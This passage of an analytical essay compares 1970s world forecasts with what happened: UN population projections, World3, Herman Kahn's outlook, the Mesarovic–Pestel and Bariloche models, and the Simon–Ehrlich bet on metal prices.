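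World population is also fairly easy to forecast thirty years ahead. The National Research Council explains that most people alive at the start of the period are still alive at the end, and errors for individual countries partly cancel. Projections for single countries thirty years ahead were wrong by 17 per cent on average, but Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most UN projections of the world total since 1968 were within 1 or 2 per cent. World3's figure for 2000 is therefore good but unremarkable.

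Splitting the UN's 1968 projection into births and deaths gives a better comparison. Weighting its rates for richer and poorer regions by population gives about 25 births and 8 deaths per 1,000 people in the late 1990s. The actual rates in 2000 were 22 and 8.5, and World3's were about 25 and 12. The UN and World3 overestimated births by about the same amount, but the UN was much closer on deaths. World3 came closer on total population only because its overestimate of deaths offset its overestimate of births.

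The UN demographers expected families to shrink as countries developed and family planning spread, but for most poorer countries they assumed the same pace of decline. Once fertility began to fall, it would drop by 5 per cent in the first five years, 10 per cent in each of the next two five-year periods and 15 per cent in each of the next three. That leaves 0.95 × 0.90² × 0.85³, or 47 per cent, of the original rate after thirty years. They also assumed no wars, famines or epidemics. Their method therefore could not have predicted a collapse, but so far assuming there would be none has worked better than World3's attempt to calculate one.

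*The Limits to Growth* forecast 7 billion people for 2000, but that figure did not come from World3. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts* compared it with an actual population that would barely reach 6 billion, which was a fair criticism of the book but not of the model.

### Herman Kahn

Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, was the best-known optimist of the period. In their 1974 paper, he and Leon Martel cited *The Limits to Growth* as an example of excessive concern about exponential growth. They expected population and world output to follow S-shaped curves that flatten because of affluence, safety and city life rather than hunger or scarce resources. Like the World3 team, they denied making predictions and called their outline a "heuristic device", although they also gave numbers.

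| Claim by Kahn and Martel | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Population growth is fastest between 1975 and 1985 | It had already peaked in the 1960s |
| World output reaches $15–20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars | About $11 trillion |
| Output per head reaches $3,000 in 2000 | About $1,750 |
| Japan overtakes the United States in output per head by 1985 | It did so about two years later at market exchange rates, then fell behind again |

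The outcomes for output start from their figure of $1,250 per head in 1974 and assume that the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, roughly the actual rate. Growth of 5 per cent would have produced nearly $18 trillion by 2000, so their forecast was close to a simple extension of the post-war boom, and it was much too high. It required output per head to grow by 3.4 per cent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.3 per cent. In the standard run, industrial output per head grows by about 1.1 per cent a year until its peak, so World3 was much closer on how fast people would get richer.

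Kahn did better on what would happen next. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he expected growth to continue well into the twenty-first century and then level off. His *Introduction to World Economic Development* summarises that book's conclusion that population would probably settle at two or three times its level at the time, and output at twenty or thirty times. Two or three times the population of the late 1970s is roughly 9 to 13 billion. The UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion is within that range, but the range is so wide that this is not much of an achievement. His explanation is more impressive, because population growth has slowed through smaller families, as he expected, while people have lived longer. It is too early to test his forecast for output.

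### The Mesarovic–Pestel and Bariloche models

Critics of World3 objected that it treated the world as a single region. The Club of Rome's next model, by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, divided the world into ten regions linked by trade. Their book *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974) argued that a worldwide collapse was unlikely but that disasters could strike individual regions well before 2050.

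Their clearest warning was that, if past trends continued, deaths from starvation in South Asia would rise catastrophically before 2025, and even more if the United States restricted food exports. Nothing like this happened. Life expectancy in South Asia rose by about twenty years between the mid-1970s and the early 2020s, and India became the world's largest exporter of rice. Their model could make a more specific forecast than World3 because it divided the world into regions.

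The model's oil runs are harder to judge. In one, the price stays low until the oil runs out and the rich economies slump. In another, the price rises gradually, substitutes arrive in time, and both buyers and sellers benefit. Real prices jumped twice in the 1970s and fell sharply in 1986, so neither run's conditions applied.

Mesarovic and Pestel were more successful with a simpler calculation about family size. They assumed that fertility would take 35 years to fall to replacement level, and calculated the eventual population if the effort to reduce it began in different years. According to OTA, the results were 7 billion for a start in 1975, 10 billion for 1985 and 12 billion for 1995. Fertility was close to replacement in 2024, so the real world most resembles the 1985 case, and the UN now projects a peak of 10.3 billion. But Mesarovic and Pestel chose the fall in fertility and its starting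 date instead of letting the model calculate them, so the match is little evidence that the rest of the model was right.

The Bariloche model, published in 1976, came from a research foundation in Argentina. Its builders objected that two-thirds of humanity already lived in the kind of crisis the Club of Rome feared for the future. They wanted to show that the world could meet everyone's basic needs if it shared resources equally, so their model divided labour and capital between food, housing, education and other goods in the way that maximised life expectancy. They assumed that all countries would follow such policies from 1980.

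In the main run, Latin America meets its basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008. No country adopted the policies the model assumed, so missing these dates would not count against it. The results for Asia are a better test. Even with equal sharing, Asia is farming all its available land by 2010, and food per head falls to starvation levels by 2040. World population reaches 11 billion that year, more than the UN now expects at any time. Asia was in fact much less equal than the model assumed, so it should have done worse than the model's results, but it has shown no sign of such a decline.

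The Bariloche team also calculated that, without redistribution, poor countries would need economic growth of 10 to 12 per cent a year to meet basic needs in the same time, and it considered such growth impossible. It was right about poor countries as a whole, but China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades.

World3 and both of these rivals calculated deaths partly from the food supply, and all three projected that hunger would raise death rates, either worldwide or in Asia. OTA noted that forecasters who had to put their assumptions into equations reached similar conclusions, while those who worked without such models avoided the issue. The forecasts for South Asia have since failed, which suggests that the modellers shared a mistake, most likely underestimating how much farmers could raise yields. Their agreement may therefore have been weaker evidence than it could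 have seemed in 1982.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The most famous test of ideas about scarcity was a bet that involved no model. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist and the author of *The Population Bomb*, expected growing demand to make raw materials more expensive. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would prevent this and challenged him to bet on it. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

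All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) describes this as the fall in the price of the $1,000 basket. But on its own figures the average fall was roughly a third, with copper down by about a fifth, tin and tungsten by more than 60 per cent, and nickel and chromium only slightly. The cheque was presumably in 1990 dollars, and since consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 per cent, it was worth about $365 in 1980 money.

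Simon was also lucky with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5 per cent, and the period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. He would have won 59 per cent of bets lasting 25 years.

These results seem to favour Ehrlich, but Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that the two men would have won about equally often. The terms of the bet may explain part of the difference. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, a basket with $200 of each rises from $400 to $500, so Ehrlich wins even though prices have no overall trend. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale by Simon, who profited if prices fell. A short seller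 can gain at most the original value of the goods, but his possible losses are unlimited. The 98 periods also overlap heavily, and the data contain only ten separate decades.

Over the long run, the best forecast for metal prices would have been no change. After inflation, the five metals cost about as much in recent years as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. This supports Simon's original claim that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. It does not show that the bet was a good test, because prices over ten years depend heavily on recessions, speculation and cartels. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money to support it.

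The bet is even less informative about World3. The model has no prices, and in the standard run extraction's share of capital stays at 5 per cent until about 2010, so cheap metals in 1990 are consistent with that run. A bet from 2010 to 2020 would have been more relevant, because extraction's share should have risen steadily during that decade. Copper, nickel and tin were all cheaper in 2020 than in 2010. That is only slight evidence against the standard run, because prices were high in 2010 after a boom in demand from China, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.
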